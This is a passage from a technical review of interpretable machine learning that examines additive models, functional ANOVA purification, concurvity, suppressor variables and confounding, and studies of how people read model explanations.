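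This fits the older results in Doohan and colleagues' review, where additive models did better on very small data sets and neural networks did better on larger ones. But pretrained models have weakened the argument for additive models on small data, because pretrained models have already learned patterns from other tables and depend less on the rows in the new one. Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained models dominated on small data sets even without tuning. With 500 rows, an additive model may still beat a dense network trained from scratch but lose to a pretrained transformer.

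Fitting one curve per input is rarely practical for images and text. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that interpretable networks need not sacrifice accuracy on images either. But some interpretable networks, such as Radenovic and colleagues' model for identifying birds, don't quantify the effect of each pixel.

### What would settle the question

To measure how additivity affects accuracy, researchers would have to vary only the restriction. They could train one type of model with single-input curves only, then with interactions between pairs of inputs, then triples, then with no limit, giving each version the same tuning time and testing it on separate data. Enouen and Liu's table of results comes close to this, but it covers only six data sets, and their dense network did suspiciously badly on one of them. Comparing an EBM with a pretrained transformer changes the restriction, the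 learning method and the amount of prior information at once.

Researchers would also need to train each version on samples of different sizes, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 rows from the same data set. If the unrestricted version's lead grew with the number of rows, the likely cause would be interactions that the curves can't represent. If the lead shrank, that would suggest that the restricted version learns more slowly. To find out what pretraining contributes, researchers could pretrain two transformers, one that returns only curves and surfaces and one without that restriction, on the same artificial tables.

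A fair test would also limit the number of plots, perhaps to 20, to keep the restricted versions readable.

Rudin's claim needs a different test because it isn't limited to additive models. Researchers could run a wide range of interpretable methods, such as those Billa and colleagues compared, on TabArena's data sets alongside the best black boxes. They would have to choose the interpretable model for each data set before seeing the test results, since picking the best of many afterwards would make it look more accurate than it is. They would also have to decide in advance how small a loss counts as "about as accurate". A lender with millions of customers might reject a drop in AUC of 0.9 percentage points that a hospital might accept in return for curves its doctors can check.

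## Whether each input's effect has a single correct value

In an additive model, the amount each input adds to a prediction can be read exactly, but another model can make the same predictions with different amounts. One reason is that a function of two inputs can include part of an effect that could instead be assigned to one of them alone. Another is that when two inputs are correlated, a model can use one in place of the other. A convention can settle how to divide the function of a pair, but it can't establish which of two correlated inputs matters. Networks that compute separate coefficients for each case can also divide the same predictions among the inputs in different ways, even when the function contains no interactions.

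### One product, several descriptions

Take f = x₁x₂, where each input is 0 or 1, so the output is 1 only when both inputs are on. Written this way, the function is all interaction. It also equals

¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

which has two main effects and an interaction. When both inputs are on, each of the four terms is ¼. This version suits data in which the inputs are independent and each is on half the time. Both main effects then average zero, and so does the interaction at any fixed value of either input.

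If each input is on in 90% of cases, the same requirements give

0.81 + 0.9(x₁ − 0.9) + 0.9(x₂ − 0.9) + (x₁ − 0.9)(x₂ − 0.9)

Switching x₁ on now changes its main effect by 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the interaction's share of the variance falls from a third to about 5%. The model and its predictions have not changed. The main effect is larger because x₁ matters only when x₂ is on, and x₂ is now on in 90% of cases.

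Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that "both on" and "at least one on" look like different kinds of interaction. If the inputs are independent and each is on half the time, the two functions have the same main effects and interactions of equal size but opposite sign. The earlier example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ can even be written with no main effects, as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1.

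This matters for research as well as for reading models. An earlier study used five artificial formulas to test whether random forests can find interactions between genetic variants, with discouraging results. One formula contained only a product, and another contained the same product plus two main effects. Lengerich and colleagues rewrote both in the form above and found identical interactions, but main effects of 0.5 in the first formula, which was meant to have none, and 1.5 in the second. They interpreted the results to mean that the forests could find interactions, but did so more readily when the inputs also had strong main effects.

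Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. If both inputs are positive, log(x₁x₂) equals log(x₁) + log(x₂), which has no interaction. An additive model can therefore represent the product with one curve per input if it predicts the logarithm, but it needs a function of both inputs if it predicts the product directly.

### Conditions that leave one answer

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) is a set of rules for dividing a function into parts. With two inputs, the division is

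f = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here f₀ is the average output, and f₁ and f₂ must average zero. The function of the pair has to satisfy a stricter condition. If w(x₁, x₂) is the proportion of cases with a given combination of values, then

- for every value of x₂, the sum of w(x₁, x₂) f₁₂(x₁, x₂) over all values of x₁ must be zero
- for every value of x₁, the sum of w(x₁, x₂) f₁₂(x₁, x₂) over all values of x₂ must be zero

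Integrals replace the sums for continuous inputs, and similar conditions apply to larger groups. Together, the conditions make f₁₂ uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, so the curves account for everything that functions of a single input can. Lengerich and colleagues call the remainder a pure interaction. GAMI-Net's clarity penalty and its training of the curves before the pairs serve a similar purpose but don't guarantee this result.

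For a given function and a given w, only one set of parts satisfies these conditions, as long as the data contain enough different combinations of values, which they wouldn't if x₂ were an exact copy of x₁.

### Purifying a finished model

Lengerich and colleagues give an algorithm, called purification, that divides a trained model in this way without changing its predictions. It works on functions that are constant within bins, such as those built from decision trees, so the function of a pair is a table of heights. For x₁x₂ with independent inputs that are on half the time, the table changes as follows:

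| Step | Both off | Only x₂ on | Only x₁ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract the average at each value of x₁ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtract the average at each value of x₂ | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The algorithm adds the averages from the second row (0 and 0.5) to the curve for x₁ and those from the third row (−0.25 and 0.25) to the curve for x₂. It then subtracts each curve's average and adds it to the constant. In a model with larger groups of inputs, it starts with the largest groups and works down to smaller ones.

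When the inputs are correlated, one pass isn't enough. Suppose that both inputs are on in 40% of cases, both are off in 40%, and each is on alone in 10%. When x₁ is on, x₂ is on 80% of the time, so the first step raises the curve for x₁ by 0.8. This is too much, because part of the 0.8 comes from x₂ tending to be on at the same time. Subtracting the averages for x₂ then makes the averages for x₁ nonzero again, so the algorithm has to repeat both steps. As it does, the rise for x₁ shrinks from 0.8 to 0.61, then to 0.54, and approaches 0.5. The interaction ends up at 0.1 when the inputs agree and −0.4 when they differ.

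Centring each input first doesn't avoid this work. In these data, the product (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) averages 0.15 instead of zero.

Lengerich and colleagues state that each pass over one input halves the amount left to move. In this example, each pass eventually removes only 40% of what is left, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would remove only 10%, so strongly correlated inputs can take longer than halving would imply. In their own tests on random tables, nearly all of the movement happened in the first round.

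They then purified models trained on real data. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the original function of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, but the purified function did not. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Before purification, many of the boosted trees' main effects had the opposite sign from those in other additive models, but they agreed much better afterward.

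EBMs need less correction because they fit a curve for each input before they fit interactions between pairs of inputs. In an EBM that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the curve for age, but it clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that was part of many interactions.

The result also depended on which distribution the researchers used for w. They tried the observed frequencies, equal weight for every combination of bins, and a mixture of the two. The choice changed the strength of the main effects in the COMPAS models and the apparent risk at urea levels near 50 in the intensive-care model. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the population the correct choice, but acknowledge that it is seldom known. Equal weighting gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, and observed frequencies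 are unreliable for the rare ones.

### Building the conditions into the network

Purification corrects a model after training. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, instead designed a network, ANOVA-TPNN, that satisfies similar conditions whatever its weights are. Its building block is a smooth step in one input:

φ(x) = 1 − σ((x − b)/γ) + c · σ((x − b)/γ)

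Here the function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b sets the step's location, and γ sets how gradual the step is. The network calculates c so that φ averages zero over the data. If the step is sharp and 75% of cases lie below it, φ is 1 below the step and −3 above it.

A curve is a weighted sum of such steps, typically 10 to 100, and training adjusts their positions, steepness and weights. A function of a pair of inputs is a weighted sum of products, each a step in one input times a step in the other. If x₁ is held fixed, the step in x₂ still averages zero, so the product does too. Park and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, the network can approximate any function that satisfies the conditions and has a limited slope.

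ANOVA-TPNN averages over each input's own distribution, as if the inputs were independent, which avoids having to estimate how often each combination of inputs occurs. Lengerich and colleagues recommend a different convention, which uses the actual frequencies of the combinations and can give different answers. Suppose the function is x₁x₂, and both inputs are on in 60% of cases, both are off in 20%, and each is on alone in 10%. Switching x₁ on changes its main effect by 0.7 under ANOVA-TPNN's convention and by 0.56 under the other.

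To test stability, Park and colleagues trained each kind of model on ten random samples from each of nine data sets. They measured how much each part varied between the ten models, relative to its size. A score of 0 means that all ten agree, and a score of 1 means that they cancel out on average. These are the results for four of the data sets:

| Data set | ANOVA-TPNN, curves only | NAM, curves only | Neural basis model, curves only | ANOVA-TPNN, with pairs | NAM, with pairs | Neural basis model, with pairs |
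|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| Wine quality | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.087 | 0.065 |
| Credit risk | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.075 |
| Letter recognition | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.075 | 0.081 |

ANOVA-TPNN was the most stable model in 17 of the 18 comparisons across the nine data sets. The exception was letter recognition with curves only. On the California data, neural basis models were barely more stable than NAMs, although Radenovic and colleagues had found the neural basis models' curves far less variable there. The two groups measured stability differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

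The conditions didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. When ANOVA-TPNN included effects for pairs of inputs, it tied with XGBoost for the best average rank among ten models, although XGBoost was clearly more accurate on some data sets, including the California prices.

Without such conditions, the parts can be misleading, as a test on artificial data shows. Park and colleagues generated data from three formulas and ranked all the single inputs and pairs by the size of their functions in each trained model. They measured how well this ranking separated the terms that were in the formula from those that weren't. On the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing, ANOVA-TPNN scored between 0.94 and 1.00, neural basis models between 0.48 and 0.52, and NAMs with pairs between 0.31 and 0.38, which is worse than guessing. Yet on the first formula, all three models had typical prediction errors within about 1% of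 one another.

Uniqueness accounts for only part of ANOVA-TPNN's stability. When Park and colleagues removed the conditions that make its parts unique, the instability score rose by between 30% and 155% on two data sets. They also adjusted trained NAMs and neural basis models with pairs so that their parts satisfied the same conditions. On the California data, the score for the latitude curve was still 0.067 for the NAM and 0.104 for the neural basis model, compared with 0.006 for ANOVA-TPNN, where lower scores mean more stability. Much of the variation in the older designs comes from the networks having learned different functions, and changing how each function is divided into parts cannot remove it.

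### Learning which parts to include

ANOVA-TPNN needs a list of parts before training starts. With 50 inputs, including every triple would require 19,600 more networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, Bayesian-TPNN, that learns the list. It starts with a set of products and repeatedly proposes a random change, such as adding a product, deleting one or changing the inputs it uses. It accepts or rejects each change based on how well the resulting model fits the data and how plausible that model was in advance, with fewer products treated as more plausible. This produces a large sample of models, which can be used to calculate an average curve for each input and an interval that shows the uncertainty.

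On Madelon, a data set with 500 inputs, Bayesian-TPNN had an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.587 for ANOVA-TPNN and 0.884 for XGBoost. The most important part of the Bayesian-TPNN model combined four inputs. The conditions give that part a unique value in every case, but being unique doesn't make its contribution readable, because nobody can plot it.

The researchers also prove that, as the number of rows grows, each part of the model approaches the corresponding part of the true function. The proof assumes that every combination of input values has some minimum chance of appearing in the data. This is a strong assumption for real tables, where inputs such as age and years of work experience can't vary independently of each other.

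Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, built the same conditions into decision trees. Trees cope better with extreme input values, which the network versions handle by first converting the inputs to approximate ranks. Park, Kong and Kim state that the division of a prediction among its inputs depends on the distribution one chooses.

### When two inputs carry the same information

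Even in models with no interactions, functions that fit the data about equally well can give the same input different effects, and none of these methods solves this problem. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ is nearly identical to x₁ in the data. The functions x₁, x₂, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ all fit about equally well. When both inputs are 2, the last function gives contributions of 6 and −4, although the prediction is 2.

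Here the models themselves differ. Each has a unique set of centred curves, so purification has nothing to correct. But the models would give different predictions for a case in which x₁ was 2 and x₂ was 5, and the data contain no such cases to show which prediction is right.

Concurvity is correlation between the transformed inputs, which are the outputs of the curves. It can occur even if the inputs themselves are uncorrelated. For example, if x₁ is spread evenly on both sides of zero and x₂ is its absolute value, the two are uncorrelated. But a V-shaped curve for x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly, so an additive model can assign x₂'s effect to either input.

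*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes adding a penalty to the prediction error when training NAMs and similar models. The penalty is a multiple of the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves. If no two curves are correlated, no combination of them can cancel out. The number of correlations grows with the square of the number of inputs, but a computer can calculate them in parallel.

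In a test on artificial data, only x₁ affected the outcome. When x₂ was an exact copy of x₁, a NAM without the penalty used both inputs. With the penalty, it relied mostly on one, but nothing in the data showed that it should be x₁. When x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁ but not identical, the penalized model was more likely to rely on x₁, because the small differences between the inputs provided some evidence of which one affected the outcome.

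Another test used a series of measurements with a daily and a weekly cycle. A flexible weekly curve can also represent the daily cycle, so without the penalty the model learned large daily and weekly patterns that partly cancelled each other. The penalty separated the two patterns with little loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tried six real tabular data sets and report that the penalty reduced concurvity without significantly harming the fit. On the California house prices, however, the average correlation between curves fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, but the typical error on test data across 60 random starts rose from about $58,000 to $64,000. That rise is about two-fifths of the NAM's advantage over linear regression, based on Agarwal and colleagues' linear regression results for the same data. On a data set about adults' incomes, the curves were almost uncorrelated to begin with, so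 there was little concurvity to reduce.

The loss of accuracy is expected, because correlated contributions can be correct. If the outcome really is x₁ + x₂ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the right contributions also have a correlation of 0.9, and the penalty pushes the model away from them. With two nearly identical inputs, the penalty would tend to give most of the credit to one, while Agarwal and colleagues' option of switching off whole subnetworks during training would tend to share it between them, and the data couldn't show which was right.

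ANOVA-TPNN and its Bayesian successor have no penalty of this kind. Their conditions keep pairwise terms from absorbing main effects, but don't prevent one input's curve from capturing another input's effect.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

These ambiguities also appear when researchers compare trained models. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several methods of training additive models on real and artificial data, and found that equally accurate models can differ or even contradict each other. Models that relied on only a few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. The researchers judged tree-based models the most trustworthy overall for their balance of accuracy, faithfulness to patterns in the data and number of inputs used. That is a reason to prefer tree-based models, but their curves are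 still not the only ones compatible with the data.

Park and colleagues trained an additive network to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was labelled male or female from 39 other attributes. Without further restrictions, its curves treated having no beard and wearing lipstick as evidence that a person was male. The researchers then retrained it, requiring the curves for 12 attributes to rise or fall in the expected direction. For one photograph of a woman, having no beard contributed +0.035 in the first model and −0.161 in the second. Accuracy was 98.5% for the first model and 98.4% for the second, so only prior knowledge about beards made the second preferable.

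Ordinary design choices have similar consequences. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 EBMs to predict bicycle rentals from at most five inputs. The models differed in whether they left out the weekday or the wind speed, how finely they divided each input's range, how many interactions they had (one to three), and which curves could only rise or only fall. All of them explained at least 83% of the variance, yet some give the wind speed a contribution of zero in every case because they don't include it.

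The researchers had 53 people with management experience rate various models and used the ratings to choose a model for each person, ending up with 44 different models. People given a matched model scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 for their conclusions about the rentals, no better than the 1.88 averaged by 55 others who were given a model at random. The ratings measured how helpful people found a model, so they aren't evidence of which curves are right.

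### Whether a stated convention is enough

One reply is that contributions don't have to be unique as long as everyone knows the rule used to calculate them. A mountain's height also depends on where one sets zero, which causes no trouble because heights on maps are measured from a stated sea level.

This reply is mostly right for dividing a known function, but the statement has to specify the input distribution. For example, two hospitals could use the same model, x₁x₂, and each purify it on its own patients. If each input is 1 for half the patients at one hospital and for 90% at the other, the first hospital will report a main effect of 0.5 and the second 0.9. A doctor who knew only that both had used the functional ANOVA might conclude that the models were different. The reported effect could also change at a single hospital if its patients changed over the years.

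Some questions have the same answer however one divides the function. In this model, switching x₁ on raises the output by 1 if x₂ is on and has no effect if x₂ is off. The convention for dividing the function matters when people want a summary, such as a single curve for x₁ or a ranking of the inputs.

When inputs are correlated, a convention for dividing the effect between them can make the answer reproducible without making it correct. Suppose a lender's data include race and neighbourhood, which are so closely related that either could account for the same differences in repayment. A training method that favours uncorrelated curves might give the whole effect to neighbourhood in one model and to race in another. If an auditor set the curve for race to zero, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, the first model's predictions would hardly change but the second's would change greatly.

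The auditor could see some of the uncertainty by training many models and checking how much their curves vary. But if the training method always gives more weight to the same input, the curves will look similar even though the data don't support that weighting. To find out which input matters, the lender would need cases in which race and neighbourhood don't go together.

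## Whether an exact effect in the model tells people what they need to know

Even when a model's contributions are exact and no other set of curves would fit the data, people can draw the wrong conclusions from them. A contribution is a step in the model's arithmetic, but doctors and lenders usually want to know something else, such as whether an input is a sign of the outcome, whether changing it would help, or whether the model makes sense.

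### An input that only cancels noise

Suppose an instrument is meant to measure y but also picks up background noise d, so its reading is x₁ = y + d. A second instrument picks up only the noise, so x₂ = d. If the noise is independent of y, x₂ alone gives no information about y. But the perfect model is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. Because the model needs x₂ to remove the noise, x₂ is called a suppressor variable.

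Suppose y and d both average zero and have standard deviations of 1 and 2. A linear model that uses only x₁ has a mean squared error of 0.8, only slightly better than the 1 from always predicting the average. Adding x₂ reduces the error to zero. When y = 1 and d = 2, x₁ contributes +3 and x₂ contributes −2. Across all cases, x₂'s contributions have a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the prediction.

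Only one set of coefficients predicts perfectly here, and retraining the model on more data would only confirm that x₂ makes a large contribution. This differs from concurvity, where the data can't show which of two inputs matters.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model must then adjust each reading for the patient's age. If normal pressure were 100 plus half the patient's age, a reading of 140 would be 25 points too high at age 30 but only 5 points too high at age 70. The model's curve for age would therefore slope downwards, and a reader might wrongly conclude that ageing protects people from the disease.

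*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. Most post-hoc methods have the same problem. According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, derives formulas for the output of several methods when two inputs have correlated noise and only the first is related to the outcome. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the irrelevant input a slightly larger weight than the relevant one, though the irrelevant input's contributions vary only about half as much.

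A common check on explanations is to remove an input and see how much worse the predictions become. This doesn't expose the problem, because removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse.

### Correcting the curves with PatternGAM

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that a shape function can be far from flat even if its input has no association with the outcome. Their correction, PatternGAM, extends a method that Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. The older method reverses the usual question and measures how much each input changes with the prediction:

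aᵢ = covariance of xᵢ and the prediction / variance of the prediction

In the example with two instruments, the prediction is y. The result is 1 for x₁, which rises with y, and 0 for x₂, which doesn't.

PatternGAM replaces the input in this formula with the output of its shape function, and measures the prediction on the scale on which the model adds. The resulting amounts are hard to compare, because shape functions can have very different scales. Clark and colleagues therefore also fit a regression with a single input for each curve, which multiplies the curve by a number bᵢ and shifts it:

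corrected curve = bᵢ × original curve + constant

If an input has no association with the outcome, bᵢ is close to zero and the corrected curve is flat. In the example, b is 0.2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the corrected contributions are 0.6 and 0, which don't add up to the prediction of 1. A reader therefore still needs the original curves to see how the model calculated the prediction.

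Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which researchers know which pixels matter. Each image contains shapes like Tetris pieces on a noisy background. In some versions, neighbouring background pixels have similar noise, so a model can use pixels outside a shape, called suppressors, to cancel the noise inside it.

The score was a form of earth mover's distance, which measures how much importance one would have to move, and how far, to match the correct pixels. Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular post-hoc methods and over the usual way of interpreting additive models. Their version of the score doesn't penalize missed pixels, so the result is evidence that fewer irrelevant pixels are marked as important, but not that all the relevant ones are found.

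They also applied PatternGAM to the COMPAS data on reoffending and to MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records. In the model of deaths in intensive care, they distinguish three kinds of input that the original curves can misrepresent. Some inputs are suppressors, which contain no information about mortality. Some are informative, but their effect in the model is the opposite of their association with mortality. Others predict mortality by themselves but have no effect in the model because other inputs provide better information. Nobody knows the correct answer for real patients, so these cases illustrate the method but can't confirm that it is right.

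### Used by the model or related to the outcome

One reply is that the original contribution was correct. The model does subtract x₂, and someone maintaining it needs to know that. If the second instrument broke and always read zero, the prediction would become y + d, with a typical error of 2. An engineer who had seen only the flat corrected curve would have no reason to check that instrument.

Haufe and colleagues accept that the weights are needed for the best prediction, but they question what it means to say that a model "uses" such an input. In the example, more background noise raises both readings equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. The prediction changes only if someone alters x₂ without altering x₁, which wouldn't happen in normal use.

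The statistical association property is a proposed minimum condition for methods that assign importance to inputs. A method has this property if it gives an input significant importance only when that input is statistically associated with the outcome. Its proponents consider it necessary for most intended uses of these methods, including checking models against expert knowledge and finding new scientific relationships.

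However, the condition is too strict for interactions. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the coins match. Together the coins determine the outcome, but neither is associated with it by itself, so the condition would give both zero importance. The condition can still work if one treats the pair as a single input, and Clark and colleagues have extended their method to pairs.

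*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes such a case. Its method, PatternLocal, applies the reversed question to a linear approximation of a model around one data point. In the paper's artificial test, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the outcome depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. LIME and KernelSHAP give x₃ substantial importance. PatternLocal gives it almost none but still gives importance to x₁ and x₂, which is sensible even though neither is associated with the outcome on its own.

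Gjølbye and colleagues also compare the inputs with the model's output instead of the true outcome, because using the true outcome "would explain the task, not the model". Someone checking a model needs to know whether an explanation describes the model or the task.

The difference matters when an auditor looks for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected attribute, such as race, only to correct for its influence on another input. For example, police may record minor offences more often in one group. A model that predicts reoffending could then lower that group's score to compensate. Setting the curve for race to zero, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, would remove that adjustment and raise the group's predicted risk.

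### Curves and causes

An input can be strongly associated with an outcome without causing it. The standard example is a study of pneumonia patients that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. Patients who also had asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals gave them intensive care early. An additive model trained on these data shows asthma lowering the predicted risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients without asthma die. Among patients with asthma, 5% die with early intensive care, but 15% would die without it. The model learns from the 5% death rate, so asthma contributes −0.75 to the log-odds of death, relative to having no asthma. Without the intensive care, asthma would contribute +0.46. If a hospital used the model to decide who could safely go home, it might send home patients with asthma, whose low death rate in the data depended on intensive care.

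A readable curve is useful here because a doctor can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, recognize the danger and remove the curve. In a dense network, the same pattern might go unnoticed. But a reader without medical training could take the curve as evidence that asthma protects people. Doctors are also likely to question only the curves that surprise them, so they may miss an equally confounded pattern that matches their expectations.

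PatternGAM isn't designed to remove the asthma effect, because asthma is associated with survival in these data. Correcting the effect requires knowing how hospitals treated the patients, which the curve doesn't show.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) build knowledge of causes into Shapley values. They argue that the usual calculation can create false associations even with two inputs, because it considers each input among cases where the others have particular values. In their example, which Clark and colleagues also present, ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, while the version that takes causes into account shows that it raises the risk.

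A reversal like this can happen when a third measurement depends on both the input and the disease. For example, if both diabetes and excess weight raise a blood measurement, a heavy person with a high reading is less likely to have diabetes than a thin person with the same reading, because their weight accounts for part of the reading. Martin and Haufe's method requires knowing which inputs affect which others, so people who hoped to learn this from the model would first have to find it out some other way.

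### How people read the models

Studies of users show that exact contributions are easy to misread. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted plots from both additive models and SHAP too much. The same year, however, Hegselmann and colleagues found that doctors mostly read the curves of an additive model correctly, though they had more trouble with complicated curves.

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested whether people can work out the effect of a change when a model adds log-odds. They sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each of six questions showed the coefficients of two small models, an initial prediction from each, and a change to one of the two inputs. One model was a logistic regression, and the other was a version that adds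 probabilities directly. Participants had to say whether each prediction would rise or fall, and by roughly how much.

Most people got the direction of an effect right with both models, but its size was much harder. For the logistic model, the most common answer about size was "don't know", and the second most common was a wrong answer. For the version that adds probabilities, most answers were correct, and the share of correct answers was between 23 and 50 percentage points higher than for the logistic model (95% confidence interval). Even so, most participants said neither model was easier to use. Thirteen preferred the version that adds probabilities, and one preferred the logistic model.

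The participants had seen examples of the model's predictions but didn't know what kind of model it was. Someone who knows that the coefficients are in log-odds can calculate the answer exactly, so the study probably overstates the difficulty for a trained user with a calculator. It is better evidence of the difficulty for a customer or manager who receives a list of coefficients without much explanation.

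The version that adds probabilities replaces the S-shaped link function with a straight line:

probability = ½ + log-odds/5.2, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off

A coefficient of 1.61 then adds 31 percentage points to anyone's predicted probability, unless the result reaches the cut-off. Dervovic and colleagues calculate that in the logistic model the same coefficient would add 26 points for a person who starts at 10% and 38 points for one who starts at 25%.

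The change hardly affected how well the models ranked borrowers. Across several financial datasets, the estimated loss in AUC was at most 0.003. But any risk below about 7% becomes exactly 0%, and any above about 93% becomes 100%. On LendingClub data, this happened to about 80% of the predictions from two of the models. A lender that charges different interest rates for risks of 1% and 6% couldn't use a model that outputs 0% for both.

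Understanding a model better doesn't always lead to better decisions. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021, people used linear models with two or eight inputs to estimate apartment prices. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had more information to process.

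The more recent studies, Rosenberger and colleagues' study of managers and the online study of locally additive curves, did not test whether people make better decisions with a readable model than with a more accurate model they can't read.

### Surfaces that are simple enough to check

Some curves and surfaces are too irregular for anyone to compare with what experts know. Koike (2026) makes this complaint in *BAM* about EBMs and NODE-GAM. The plots of their functions of pairs of inputs are full of sharp local changes, and a practitioner can't tell which are real.

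Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM) uses only one kind of shape, a smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Eight numbers describe each shape: its height or depth, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and four widths, which let it be steeper on some sides than on others. The model adds up a fixed number of these shapes and a constant. It learns which two inputs each shape uses during training, as in NODE-GAM. If both inputs are the same, the shape becomes a curve for that input.

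A BAM with three shapes can predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first shape raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, who died, the three contributions are +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097. With a constant of −0.010, the total is about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% predicted chance of survival.

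A historian could check these three claims in a few minutes. But the passenger's sex affects both the first and the third shape, so the model doesn't quantify the effect of sex separately. Koike also leaves open whether different sets of shapes could give the same predictions.

The tests used five-fold cross-validation and a BAM with 15 shapes. The first three rows give typical errors, so lower is better. Higher is better in the last three.

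| Data set | Linear or logistic regression | EBM, curves only | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Data about adults (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
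| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike concludes that BAM is about as accurate as standard additive models and approaches the accuracy of those that include pairs of inputs. This fits the bicycle data, where BAM closes two-thirds of the accuracy gap between the two EBMs. It is generous for the Adult and diabetes data, where BAM's accuracy is close to that of logistic regression, which is easier to read. The differences on the Titanic data are much smaller than the variation between test runs.

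More shapes generally make the model more accurate but give the reader more to check. Koike compared the plots by eye and didn't test whether people understand a BAM better or find more errors with it. A smooth curve can also hide a real irregularity. For example, a model that allowed only broad, smooth shapes would make it hard to see the sudden drop in risk that revealed the filled-in PF ratios in Agarwal and colleagues' intensive-care model.

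### Inputs that mean something

An input's contribution can only be as informative as the input itself. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore recommend choosing inputs that are meaningful in practice, that experts expect to have an effect in one direction, or that are known causes of the outcome.

Single pixels have none of these properties. The pixel in row 20 and column 30 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly shifts the ear to a neighbouring pixel. A single curve relating that pixel's brightness to the prediction would therefore average over unrelated things. B-cos networks instead calculate a separate coefficient for every pixel in each image, but a reader still can't judge whether a contribution of +0.02 from one pixel makes sense. People look at the whole map of contributions and guess what the bright areas have in common.

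Language models have a similar problem because they divide text into words and fragments of words. In "not bad at all", "bad" helps express approval. An exact positive contribution from "bad" would be correct, but the reader would have to work out that it depends on "not". If the model splits an unusual word into three fragments, each fragment gets its own contribution, although the reader knows only what the whole word means.

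Maps of pixel contributions can also highlight whatever stands out in an image. *Feature salience* (2026) trained three sets of models on photographs of cats and dogs. For the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish them. For the second, half of each had one, so it didn't help. The third set was trained without watermarks. The study reports that Integrated Gradients and four other post-hoc methods highlighted the watermark in test images for all three sets, as did a simple edge-detecting filter that doesn't use a model.

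The maps may still have described the models accurately. For the models trained without watermarks, the AUC fell from 0.897 on clean photographs to 0.850 when half of the test photographs had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their predictions. But the maps couldn't show whether a model had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog or the watermark had merely disrupted its predictions. The study didn't test networks with built-in contributions, but they could have the same limitation.

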